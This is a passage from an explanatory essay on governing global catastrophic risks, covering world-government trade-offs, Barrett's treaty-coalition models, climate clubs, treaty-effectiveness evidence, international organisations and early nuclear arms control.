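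Competition can also lead to outcomes people don't want. Assadi gives the example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Assadi thinks a world government, or strong coordination among several powers, could stop this kind of process. Losing competition therefore matters most in areas such as schools and taxes, where countries can learn from one another's results, and less in arms races, where competition is itself dangerous.

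### The danger of getting there

States might fight rather than submit to a world government. Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised this objection to the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation. He thought the plan perfectly rational, but he didn't expect Europe's rulers to accept it voluntarily, so he believed only a revolution could bring it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that the upheaval might cause more immediate suffering than the federation could prevent over the following centuries. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so a war to unite the world could cause the kind of catastrophe that a world government is meant to prevent.

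The strength of this objection depends on whether unification needs a war. Caplan thinks that any major move towards world government will happen democratically or not at all. He points out that much of Europe has moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without military conquest, and he thinks something similar could happen worldwide over several centuries. That would be too slow to help against a danger that arrives in the next few decades. A quick and violent route might also make tyranny more likely, since *Singleton* found that regimes seem especially prone to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change.

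Bostrom suggested to Caplan that doing nothing is also risky, because a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate all the others. He suggested that a democratic world government might protect better against that. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, no country was likely to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to subjugate the rest.

### How much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting?

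An invented example shows how these dangers might compare with the benefits. Suppose that without a world government, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent each year. The chance of at least one in a century is then 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or about 18 percent. Suppose also that a world government would cut that yearly risk to 0.05 percent but would add a yearly risk of permanent tyranny.

| Invented case | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of permanent tyranny | Chance of either within a century |
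|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.2% | 0% | About 18% |
| World government, safer version | 0.05% | 0.1% | About 14% |
| World government at break-even | 0.05% | 0.15% | About 18% |
| World government, riskier version | 0.05% | 0.2% | About 22% |

The world government removes 0.15 percentage points of yearly catastrophe risk, so it breaks even if it adds the same amount of tyranny risk and the two outcomes are equally bad. If tyranny were twice as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even point would fall to about 0.07 percent a year, and if it were half as bad, it would rise to about 0.3 percent. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The example also assumes that tyranny can't arise without a world government. If there were already a 0.05 percent yearly risk of tyranny through conquest, and a world government removed it, the break-even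 point would be 0.2 percent.

Nobody knows the real risk of tyranny. Somin supposes, for illustration, that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance over a century would then be 63 percent. (Somin gives 37 percent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship.) A 63 percent risk is far above the break-even point, but it includes dictatorships that might later fall.

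Caplan gives a 5 percent chance, which he admits is a guess, that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, 25 percent is about 0.03 percent a year, or about 0.06 percent if the world government existed for only half of that time. With the invented catastrophe risks above, Caplan's odds would favour a world government, unless permanent tyranny were several times as bad as the catastrophe. Caplan would probably reject those catastrophe risks, since he warns that a world government might do major harm for minor gains.

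The table also leaves out the risk of the transition. If creating the safer world government had about a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophic war, that would cancel out its advantage in the first century.

### Would divided or narrow power be safer?

A federal constitution could limit the central authority. Somin accepts that this might help, but points out that central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that crises tend to break constitutional limits. But all three countries are still democracies, so the growth of central power doesn't show that tyranny is likely.

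*Singleton* explains that a safeguard can reduce the risk of tyranny without changing whether a world government is worth having. In the invented example, federal checks that cut the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would make a world government worth having. Checks that cut it from 0.5 to 0.3 percent would prevent more tyranny but would not be enough, because the remaining risk would still be too high.

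Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between independent states and a supreme ruler. His republican security theory, which *Bounding Power* traces to classical antiquity, holds that people need protection from both anarchy, where nothing restrains violence between states, and hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler. As technology advances, people need this protection across a larger area. Deudney concludes that security now requires a world government whose parts restrain one another.

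He calls this kind of structure "negarchy", and his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) gives the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example. The Union shows that states can share a government without giving one ruler all the power. But it ended in a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people, the kind of outcome Waltz feared.

Somin also warns that a world government with the only nuclear weapons could use them on a rebellious region without the fear of retaliation that has helped to prevent nuclear war since 1945. Deudney's proposal that several separate authorities must agree before the weapons are used could reduce this danger, because a tyrant would need to control all of them. But it could also delay a legitimate response to an emergency, because any one authority could block it.

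Other proposals divide power by subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge would give a world government the final say in some areas and states the final say in others. A unifixion post recommends a narrower version, in which a central authority would have real power over a single urgent task. It borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined a world of small, very different nations under a body called UniGov. UniGov can override any nation, but only to protect people's right to leave. This would answer Somin's objection about exit and still let the nations compete.

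Such an authority would be hard to keep narrow. The post itself argues that the US Constitution gave the federal government limited powers, and that President Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext to exceed them. Caplan describes how a global environmental agency could grow similarly. Environmental policy affects much of the economy, so an agency with enough power to achieve its goals would run a large part of its members' domestic policy. It might eventually become a full political union.

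The power an agency needs for a single task depends on the danger. Inspectors looking for bomb material can concentrate on places such as enrichment plants and reactors. An agency that had to stop anyone from building a weapon at home would also have only one task, but Bostrom's example of how to do it was a camera around every person's neck. Countries could protect themselves by keeping their own armies and the right to withdraw. A great power could then defy an oppressive agency, but it could also defy a justified order to stop something dangerous.

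## When can a small coalition protect everyone?

An alliance can't compel outsiders to help. It can protect the world only if its members' own efforts are enough, or if enough outsiders decide to join. How far the members can get alone depends on the kind of protection, and Barrett sorts global public goods along these lines in the book *Why Cooperate?*

Some goods, such as asteroid deflection, need only one successful effort, so a coalition with one capable member can protect everyone. Even then, if several countries are capable, each may wait for another to pay.

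Other goods depend on the weakest link. Smallpox had to disappear from every country, because if it had survived in one, all the others would have had to keep vaccinating. A small coalition can't achieve this alone, though it can pay for the work in countries that lack money or doctors. Protection against an engineered virus is similar if any laboratory could release one, but money won't help much if a government refuses to inspect its laboratories.

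Limiting climate change depends on the total cut in emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a coalition helps in proportion to how much it cuts. A small coalition can make most of the cuts if its members are the largest emitters.

Barrett's category of mutual restraint covers things that states agree not to do, such as testing nuclear weapons. A small coalition is enough if it includes everyone who can do the forbidden thing, but the number who can tends to grow as technology spreads. Restraint is also hard to maintain when anyone who breaks it gains an advantage over the rest, as AI companies fear their rivals would.

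### Why the fifth member leaves

Free riding is a particular problem when protection depends on total effort, because every contribution helps but none is essential. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, so members need their own reasons to comply. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) reduced the problem to a model that needs little more than arithmetic. The numbers that follow are invented, but the reasoning is Barrett's.

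Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each can take one action, such as closing its coal plants. A country that acts gives up 3.5 units, and every country, including the one that acts, gains 1. If a coalition of *z* countries acts, each member gains *z* − 3.5 and each outsider gains *z*. A country deciding on its own would give up 3.5 to get 1, so it does nothing. Yet if all 100 acted, each would gain 96.5, for a total of 9,650.

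Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself, which is always to do nothing. Three signatories would each lose 0.5 by acting (3 − 3.5), so they don't act, but four would each gain 0.5 (4 − 3.5), so they do. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.

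If a fifth member joins, each of the five gets 1.5. But if one of them leaves, the remaining four still find it worthwhile to act, so the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5. One member therefore leaves, and no other outsider wants to take its place. The treaty settles at four members, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

Each of the 4 members gains 0.5 and each of the 96 outsiders gains 4, for a total of 4 × 0.5 + 96 × 4 = 386. The small coalition therefore protects everyone, but it delivers only 4 percent of the possible total gain. Keeping the treaty open to all makes no difference, because outsiders gain eight times as much as members.

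A higher cost makes a larger coalition stable, because the others will stop sooner if somebody leaves. But it also leaves less to gain from cooperating:

| Cost of acting | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 100 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 197 | 9,850 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 50.5 | 51 | About 2,525 | 4,950 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Barrett concludes that a voluntary treaty can get every country to cooperate fully only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

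Countries could try to prevent desertion with a threat, but Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that have to carry it out would not, as a group, prefer to call it off. Suppose all 100 countries sign a treaty under which everyone stops acting if anyone leaves. A deserter would lose 96.5, which should be enough to deter it if it believed the threat. But the other 99 could still get 95.5 each by continuing to act. They would do better to renegotiate than to give this up to punish one country, and the deserter knows it.

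The limit remains even when countries deal with each other repeatedly. In Barrett's version, a country that has broken the agreement makes amends by acting alone for a period while the others do nothing. With four countries, the other three each get 1 from this, more than the 0.5 they would get by resuming cooperation at once, so they would insist on it. With five, resuming at once would give each of the others 1.5, so they would rather forgive.

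The treaty model also assumes that countries always comply with the treaties they sign. Scholars dispute whether they do, and why. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. Others credit a strong norm of keeping one's word. Barrett argues that even perfect compliance would leave the coalition at four, because no norm obliges a state to sign, so better inspections would not enlarge it.

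### Making it worse to stay out

In the example, once a coalition is acting, a country that joins gives up 3.5 and gains 1 from its own action. This net loss of 2.5 keeps it out. It would join if a penalty on outsiders or a benefit reserved for members exceeded 2.5.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed such a penalty for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide, and all members would charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions, assumed that each would pursue its own economic interest, and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

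Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough for full or nearly full participation. At $50 a ton, the club needed a tariff of 5 percent or more, which secured over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100 a ton, the club largely failed, and even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in. A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive but does not increase the tariff's cost to outsiders.

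Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club that has a carbon price of $25 and already includes the other rich countries. With no tariff, the US would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Much of that advantage would come from charging tariffs on the countries still outside, and would disappear if they all joined. Even without that gain, the US would be about $7 billion better off inside.

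The tariff also avoids the problem with threats. Members who stop cutting emissions to punish a deserter hurt themselves, whereas a small tariff tends to benefit the country that charges it, at the exporter's expense. The country benefits only if the exporter doesn't retaliate, and Nordhaus assumes that a change in trade law would forbid retaliation. Countries that refuse to join a climate treaty might well reject that change too. Nordhaus warns that the club could damage the open trading system, and that it is worth having only if the benefits clearly justify the risk.

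More recently, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that a club like Nordhaus's could achieve between 33 and 68 percent of the global optimum, which is less favourable but still large. A more familiar proposal, taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, would achieve only 3.4 percent. Such a tax affects only goods that cross a border, and Nordhaus points out that the United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates.

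The club's starting size also matters, because outsiders can easily ignore a tariff charged by only a few countries. Suppose each member in the 100-country example can impose a penalty of 0.05 on every outsider. A club of 40 imposes a total of 2 on each outsider, which is less than the 2.5 cost of joining, so members gradually leave. A club of 60 imposes 3, so outsiders join, which raises the penalty on the rest until every country is in. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions against outsiders in a similar way. For dangers other than climate change, the country causing the most concern may hardly trade with anyone, so a tariff would put little pressure on it.

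Benefits that only members receive can also give countries a reason to join and stay. Nordhaus defines a club as a voluntary group that shares the cost of something useful to its members. It succeeds if membership is worth the dues for every member, members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and nobody wants to leave. Military alliances and trade agreements can meet these conditions, but an alliance that offered only protection from a pandemic could not, because outsiders would be protected too. It would have to offer members something else, such as shared research or access to markets. Vaccines would be a poor choice, since withholding them from outsiders would help the disease spread.

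Members could also pay reluctant countries to join, but Nordhaus thinks this tends to make a coalition unstable. Suppose three regions gain 300 units by cooperating, share them equally, and decide by majority. Two of them can then vote for a new division of 110, 110 and 80. The third can offer one of the two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. Nordhaus calls this the stab-in-the-back syndrome and leaves payments out of the model. This instability is a problem for weakest-link dangers, where paying poorer countries is often the most direct solution.

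### A cliff that everyone can see

Free riding also loses its appeal if countries know exactly how much effort will prevent a disaster, because each then knows, like Hume's neighbours draining their meadow, that the project will fail if it doesn't do its part. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten.

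Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 and up to 10 more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The group could buy only 100 of the cheap chips, so it needed at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

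If the other nine students bought 15 chips each, the tenth could spend €6 on 15 more and avoid losing €15. Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips. In both groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups played with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20, and all succeeded.

Results were very different when the threshold was uncertain. Students knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Within that range, each additional chip cut the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student on top of the usual 5 cents. A student who bought an expensive chip therefore paid €1 and got back 20 cents, although the chip was worth €2 to the whole group.

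These groups bought 77 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, the average was 80. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the disaster, and 16 of them had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. Students who were uncertain only about the threshold pledged slightly more than those who knew it, but 82 percent of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

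Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested 500 students to find how uncertain the threshold must be before cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, an expensive chip cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer, more than the chip costs. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the same chip is worth only 75 cents, or 80 cents including the usual payment, which is less than it costs. In theory, cooperation should break down when the range is just under 16 chips wide. In the experiment, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe when the range was 145 to 155, but every group met with disaster when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

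In real negotiations, the hope is that science will narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a warning on 240 people, who contributed over ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold was a known $120 for some groups and anything from $0 to $240 for the others. Halfway through, some of the groups with the uncertain threshold unexpectedly received a narrower range. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent disaster, and a vaguer one of $84 to $156 was not enough. By the time a warning arrives, a group may already have fallen behind on contributions, and its members may have lost trust in each other.

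Governments can gather more information than students playing for a few euros, and they have years to bargain. But the same arithmetic would apply to them, and few global dangers have a threshold that anyone can locate. Nobody knows how many careless laboratories the world can have without a catastrophe, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million.

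A threshold helps a small coalition most when the coalition's members are large. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a case where the world can't avoid a catastrophe unless China and the United States both cut their emissions. Each country would want to act if it trusted enough others to do the same.

### A few strict members or many lax ones?

Founders who can't penalise outsiders may still attract them by asking for less, but this can reduce the total cut in emissions. Suppose that five countries with equal emissions would accept cuts of up to 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A treaty that sets one rule for all five can require only 10 percent, so the cuts add up to 50 percent of one country's emissions. A treaty between the two most willing countries can require 40 percent, so the cuts add up to 80 percent.

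The smaller, deeper treaty is better for the climate, but it may be worse for a weakest-link danger such as a laboratory accident, because it leaves three countries with no common rules. But a broad treaty with very weak rules may not prevent the accident either.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that founders can largely escape the trade-off by admitting members in stages, much as the United States later did with the Proliferation Security Initiative. The most committed countries begin alone, and others join as they become willing to accept the same demanding rules. The agreement would be deeper at every stage than one that admitted everyone at the start. In the example, the two founders might agree on cuts of 40 percent and trade more freely with each other. The third country, which would accept only 30 percent for the climate's sake, might accept 40 to get the trade, bringing the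 total cuts to 120.

Sequential admission works only if outsiders have a reason to join. In Barrett's model, a treaty with four founders would never gain a fifth member. The strategy is more convincing for a trade bloc or a military alliance, which can keep its main benefits for members, than for a treaty whose main benefit reaches everyone.

Gilligan (2004) objected that some of the most important organisations did not grow this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the World Trade Organization, admitted India at independence even though India was one of the most protectionist countries in the world. It later admitted many former colonies almost automatically. The founders of the International Monetary Fund also wanted as many members as possible, and the Fund opened in 1946 with 39.

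Gilligan also argues that breadth need not reduce depth if members can take on different obligations. If each of the five countries above made the largest cut it would accept, the total would be 150, more than under any other arrangement. But each country would have a reason to understate what it was willing to do. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* adds that breadth and depth may come into conflict as an organisation takes in more members, even if they didn't conflict when it was founded. The paper looks for this effect in the world trade system, where decisions need consensus.

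### What the models leave out

Barrett's model assumes 100 identical countries, but real countries differ. If one country in the model gained 10 from each action instead of 1, it would act alone, since its gain would exceed the full cost of 3.5, and the other 99 would benefit too. In a simple climate model by Nordhaus, countries act independently, and each sets a carbon price equal to the best global price times its share of the world economy. With 100 equal countries, the average price would be 1 percent of the best price. Because a few real economies are so large, the average is about 12 percent, which is much better but still far too low.

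The claim that stable coalitions must be small also depends on the formulas economists chose. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) point out that the consensus came from particular examples. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) assume that members take only partial account of one another's interests, and find that a coalition can then be large and keep growing over time. This fits the idea that a treaty that requires less of its members can keep more of them.

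Actual treaties have more than four members. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries, with well over a hundred in some. This is consistent with the model, which allows for large treaties where there is little to gain. A large membership may also mean that the treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's 2003 review of existing treaties found very few that had induced countries to invest much more in a global public good than they would have on their own. The ones that succeeded had penalties unrelated to the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions.

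## Do treaties and international bodies work better when authority is centralised?

A single body, the World Trade Organization, oversees most world trade, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used contrasts like this to ask whether one institution should govern AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Their examples come from fields older than AI, so most of their reasoning also applies to other global dangers.

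A central body tends to have more political power. WTO members must generally offer one another equal terms, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. The UN Environment Programme has no such influence, and other environmental bodies don't have to give way to it. For example, from 1987 the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that governments didn't agree to phase down until 2016. But even the WTO's power depends on its strongest members, as the United States showed by blocking appointments to its appeals court.

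Centralising also makes it easier to take part. A government with few diplomats can't attend every meeting and report to every secretariat, and charities have the same problem. Rhodes and Kemp cite a database that lists 1,300 environmental agreements among several countries and over 2,200 between two countries.

However, central institutions can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. It took 19 countries 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut.

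Both sets of trade talks took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so centralisation alone can't explain the difference. The later talks had many more parties, and also dealt with services, patents and the creation of the WTO. They also covered more pairs of countries per month. The 19 countries in the first talks formed 171 possible pairs and the 125 in the later ones formed 7,750, which works out to about 21 pairs a month in the first talks and 85 in the later ones. A central forum can therefore be slow but still faster than negotiating pair by pair, though that is little help if the danger arrives before the talks end.

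Cihon and colleagues also worry that outside interests may capture a central body, or that it may be unable to adapt. Critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, but rich companies and powerful states can afford to send people to every forum, so dividing authority doesn't necessarily keep them out.

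A system of many institutions would collapse completely only if all of them failed at once, but this is reassuring only if they back each other up. If each one supervises different laboratories, a single failure could be enough to release a virus. A central body also need not collapse when a member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can prompt reform.

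Forum shopping and policy coordination can also count for or against centralisation. In forum shopping, governments take an issue to whichever institution suits them. When developing countries pressed for discussion of patents and trade in a UN body, rich countries resisted and moved the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and obtained a ban that the original talks had failed to deliver. On policy coordination, a single body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes adjust to each other without being told to, as when shipping and aviation agencies adopt climate measures, though this can take decades.

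Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Since fragmentation will probably continue for now, they also recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. Their examples show how centralising can help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

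### When overlapping bodies help

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued that polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making bodies manage a shared problem, can often work better than control by a single body. In the 1970s, Ostrom and colleagues compared police departments in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrolling, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

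Ostrom applied the idea to the climate in 2010. Cities and countries do not have to wait for a global treaty, because some ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Governments can try different policies and copy the ones that work. Ostrom acknowledged that free riding would remain a problem and polluting firms might move to places with weaker rules.

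The police departments had common courts and laws above them, which sovereign states lack. Policy experiments are also much less attractive when a failure could kill millions of people. Cities can safely compare ways of reducing traffic, but countries can't safely wait for a pandemic to find out which laboratory rules are too weak.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor made a related argument in 2011 about the "regime complex" for climate change, a loosely linked set of institutions that falls between one comprehensive institution and a collection of unconnected ones. They argued that governments had created so many climate bodies because their interests differed and they were unsure what cutting emissions would cost or what other countries would do. A loose set of institutions can adapt more easily in such conditions, and willing countries can go ahead without everyone's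 consent.

Keohane and Victor judged a regime complex by, among other things, whether its rules were compatible and clear, whether anyone could hold its institutions to account, and whether it was fair and likely to last. If the rules conflict, governments can choose the weakest. Overlap is therefore most promising where each contribution helps by itself and mistakes do only local harm, and much riskier where a single gap exposes everyone.

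### What happens after states sign a treaty?

A team led by Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, published the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reported that the team had searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

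To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some of those treaties may have failed, while others may have had too few good studies to detect an effect.

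Of the four design features the team examined in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed likely to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team also found suggestive evidence that treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators had to satisfy more governments. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included plans to compare treaties by enforcement and number of parties, so it is less likely that they found these patterns merely by trying many comparisons.

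These results favour a small group with real penalties over a large forum that relies on reports and complaints. They don't show that authority must be central, since a treaty can have penalties without a central enforcer. In the WTO, for example, the injured country applies the penalty itself by raising its tariffs.

The comparison between fields is less secure, because a Z-statistic doesn't measure the size of an effect. An estimated improvement of 1 percent with a standard error of 0.25 gives a Z of 4, while an improvement of 10 percent with a standard error of 8 gives only 1.25. Economists have decades of trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, so better data could account for part of the trade treaties' lead.

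Selection bias could also distort the results in either direction, because states choose which treaties to join. A pollution treaty that changes nothing may look effective if the countries that sign it were already reducing pollution, and a human rights treaty may look harmful if governments with bad records sign it to escape criticism. The review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments had signed it for diplomatic rewards.

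Other researchers dispute how harmful that convention was. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. It cites an earlier analysis by Beth Simmons, which found that ratification had a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no countries outside it to use for comparison.

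The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case adding penalties to other treaties might stop governments from signing them. Treaties against rare catastrophes are even harder to evaluate. Nuclear wars, for example, are too rare for researchers to observe whether a treaty has made them less frequent.

### Active, dormant and dead organisations

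Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined whether international organisations keep working after states create them. The study covered 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all with a secretariat and the aim of free trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive.

For the others, Gray used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An active organisation was "alive" if its members traded at least as much as the model predicted, and a "zombie" if they traded less. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead. These percentages pool many years, and an organisation could recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became a zombie in 1994 but was alive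 again by 2013.

The distinction between living and zombie organisations is rough. Economists fit a gravity model so that its overestimates and underestimates balance out, which means some groups would probably fall below the prediction even if every organisation did its job. Organisations can also succeed outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

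Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real power to shape decisions. They also did better if their headquarters were somewhere people wanted to live, which Gray measured by the US State Department's hardship pay for each city (nothing in Brussels, 50 percent of salary in Freetown, Sierra Leone). The number of competing organisations in the region had no significant effect. These results suggest that an alliance may fail if it is so lean that its staff can't do anything, but they don't support the idea that overlap causes organisations to fail. The link with staff power could run the other way, since members that already cooperate well may be more willing to give staff power.

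A wider study, *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. This is compatible with Gray's 10 percent because Gray's percentages also count each year an organisation was active. An organisation that worked for 50 years and then closed counts in the wider study only as one that ceased to exist.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) separates an organisation's activity from its success. An organisation can be busy without achieving much, and it may be worth keeping even when it has little to do. The body that coordinated the Marshall Plan in Europe had much less to do once the aid ended, but its members still used it to negotiate its transformation into the OECD in 1961.

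Gray also compares four Caribbean organisations whose members faced similar conditions. The West Indian Federation united ten territories in 1958 and had collapsed by 1962, after disputes over money, representation and the site of the capital. The Association of Caribbean States had a large and varied membership, and gave up its plans for economic integration. The Caribbean Community produces many plans but often fails to carry them out, partly because its secretariat has little power to enforce them.

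The most successful of the four was the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, which had fewer, more similar members and a narrower mandate than the others. But it also had broad powers, with a monetary union and regional institutions that could draft legislation. Four cases are too few to tell whether its size, its members' similarity or its powers mattered most.

### Who covers each danger?

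In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the institutions responsible for each catastrophic hazard. They gave expert judgements about coverage and did not measure the institutions' effects. States have since adopted new agreements on pandemics and AI, so the pandemic and AI rows are the most out of date.

| Danger | Main institutions in 2019 | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-proliferation and test-ban treaties, nuclear inspectors, US–Russian agreements | Arsenals large enough for a nuclear winter; little planning for the aftermath |
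| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Health, animal and food agencies; two weapons treaties | No verification for biological weapons; weak national health systems |
| Climate change | UN climate convention, Paris Agreement and many other bodies | No rapid response to tipping points; no limits on fossil fuel extraction |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Non-binding decisions under the biodiversity convention | Almost no binding rules |
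| Asteroids | UN space committee, space agencies and scientists | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanoes | Mainly scientific networks | No responsible global body or standard alert levels |
| Human-level AI | Company self-regulation and expert groups | No direct international law |
| Unknown risks | Scattered forecasting exercises | No established system for finding new threats |

Centralisation doesn't explain which dangers had the best coverage. Climate change had a central UN convention, but governments were not on course to avoid dangerous warming. Asteroid experts had no power over states, yet worked together well on detection and deflection. Super-eruptions received less attention than asteroids, even though they happen about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic impacts about once every several hundred thousand. However, people can't prevent an eruption, so a similar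 group of experts would have less to do.

Some comparisons favour stronger or more unified rules. Rhodes and Kemp attribute the ozone treaties' success largely to enforcement and to limits on trade with countries that had not joined. They also think splitting nitrogen pollution targets among several agreements has held back progress, and they would prefer a more integrated system.

The case for common planning is clearest for the aftermath of a disaster. A nuclear war, a super-eruption or a large asteroid could each cool the Earth and ruin harvests, so the same food reserves and emergency plans could help with all three. The UN's disaster office concentrates on less extreme natural hazards. Rhodes and Kemp call better general preparation an obvious priority, and suggest a UN-wide coordinating body if work on one danger might make another worse.

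## How have states limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

Governments have tried several of these designs to limit weapons of mass destruction. In 1946 they debated a central body that would own the dangerous technology. Since then they have signed broad treaties, with and without inspectors, and formed small groups whose members agree not to sell certain goods. Comparisons between the designs are rough because the weapons also differ, but few other dangers allow as many comparisons.

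### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee how the world could control atomic energy. The committee answered that March in the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report separated "safe" activities, which countries could carry out themselves, from "dangerous" ones such as mining and enriching uranium, which an international authority would run. The committee doubted that inspectors alone could police national plants, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be evidence of cheating. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report also argued that an authority confined to enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats.

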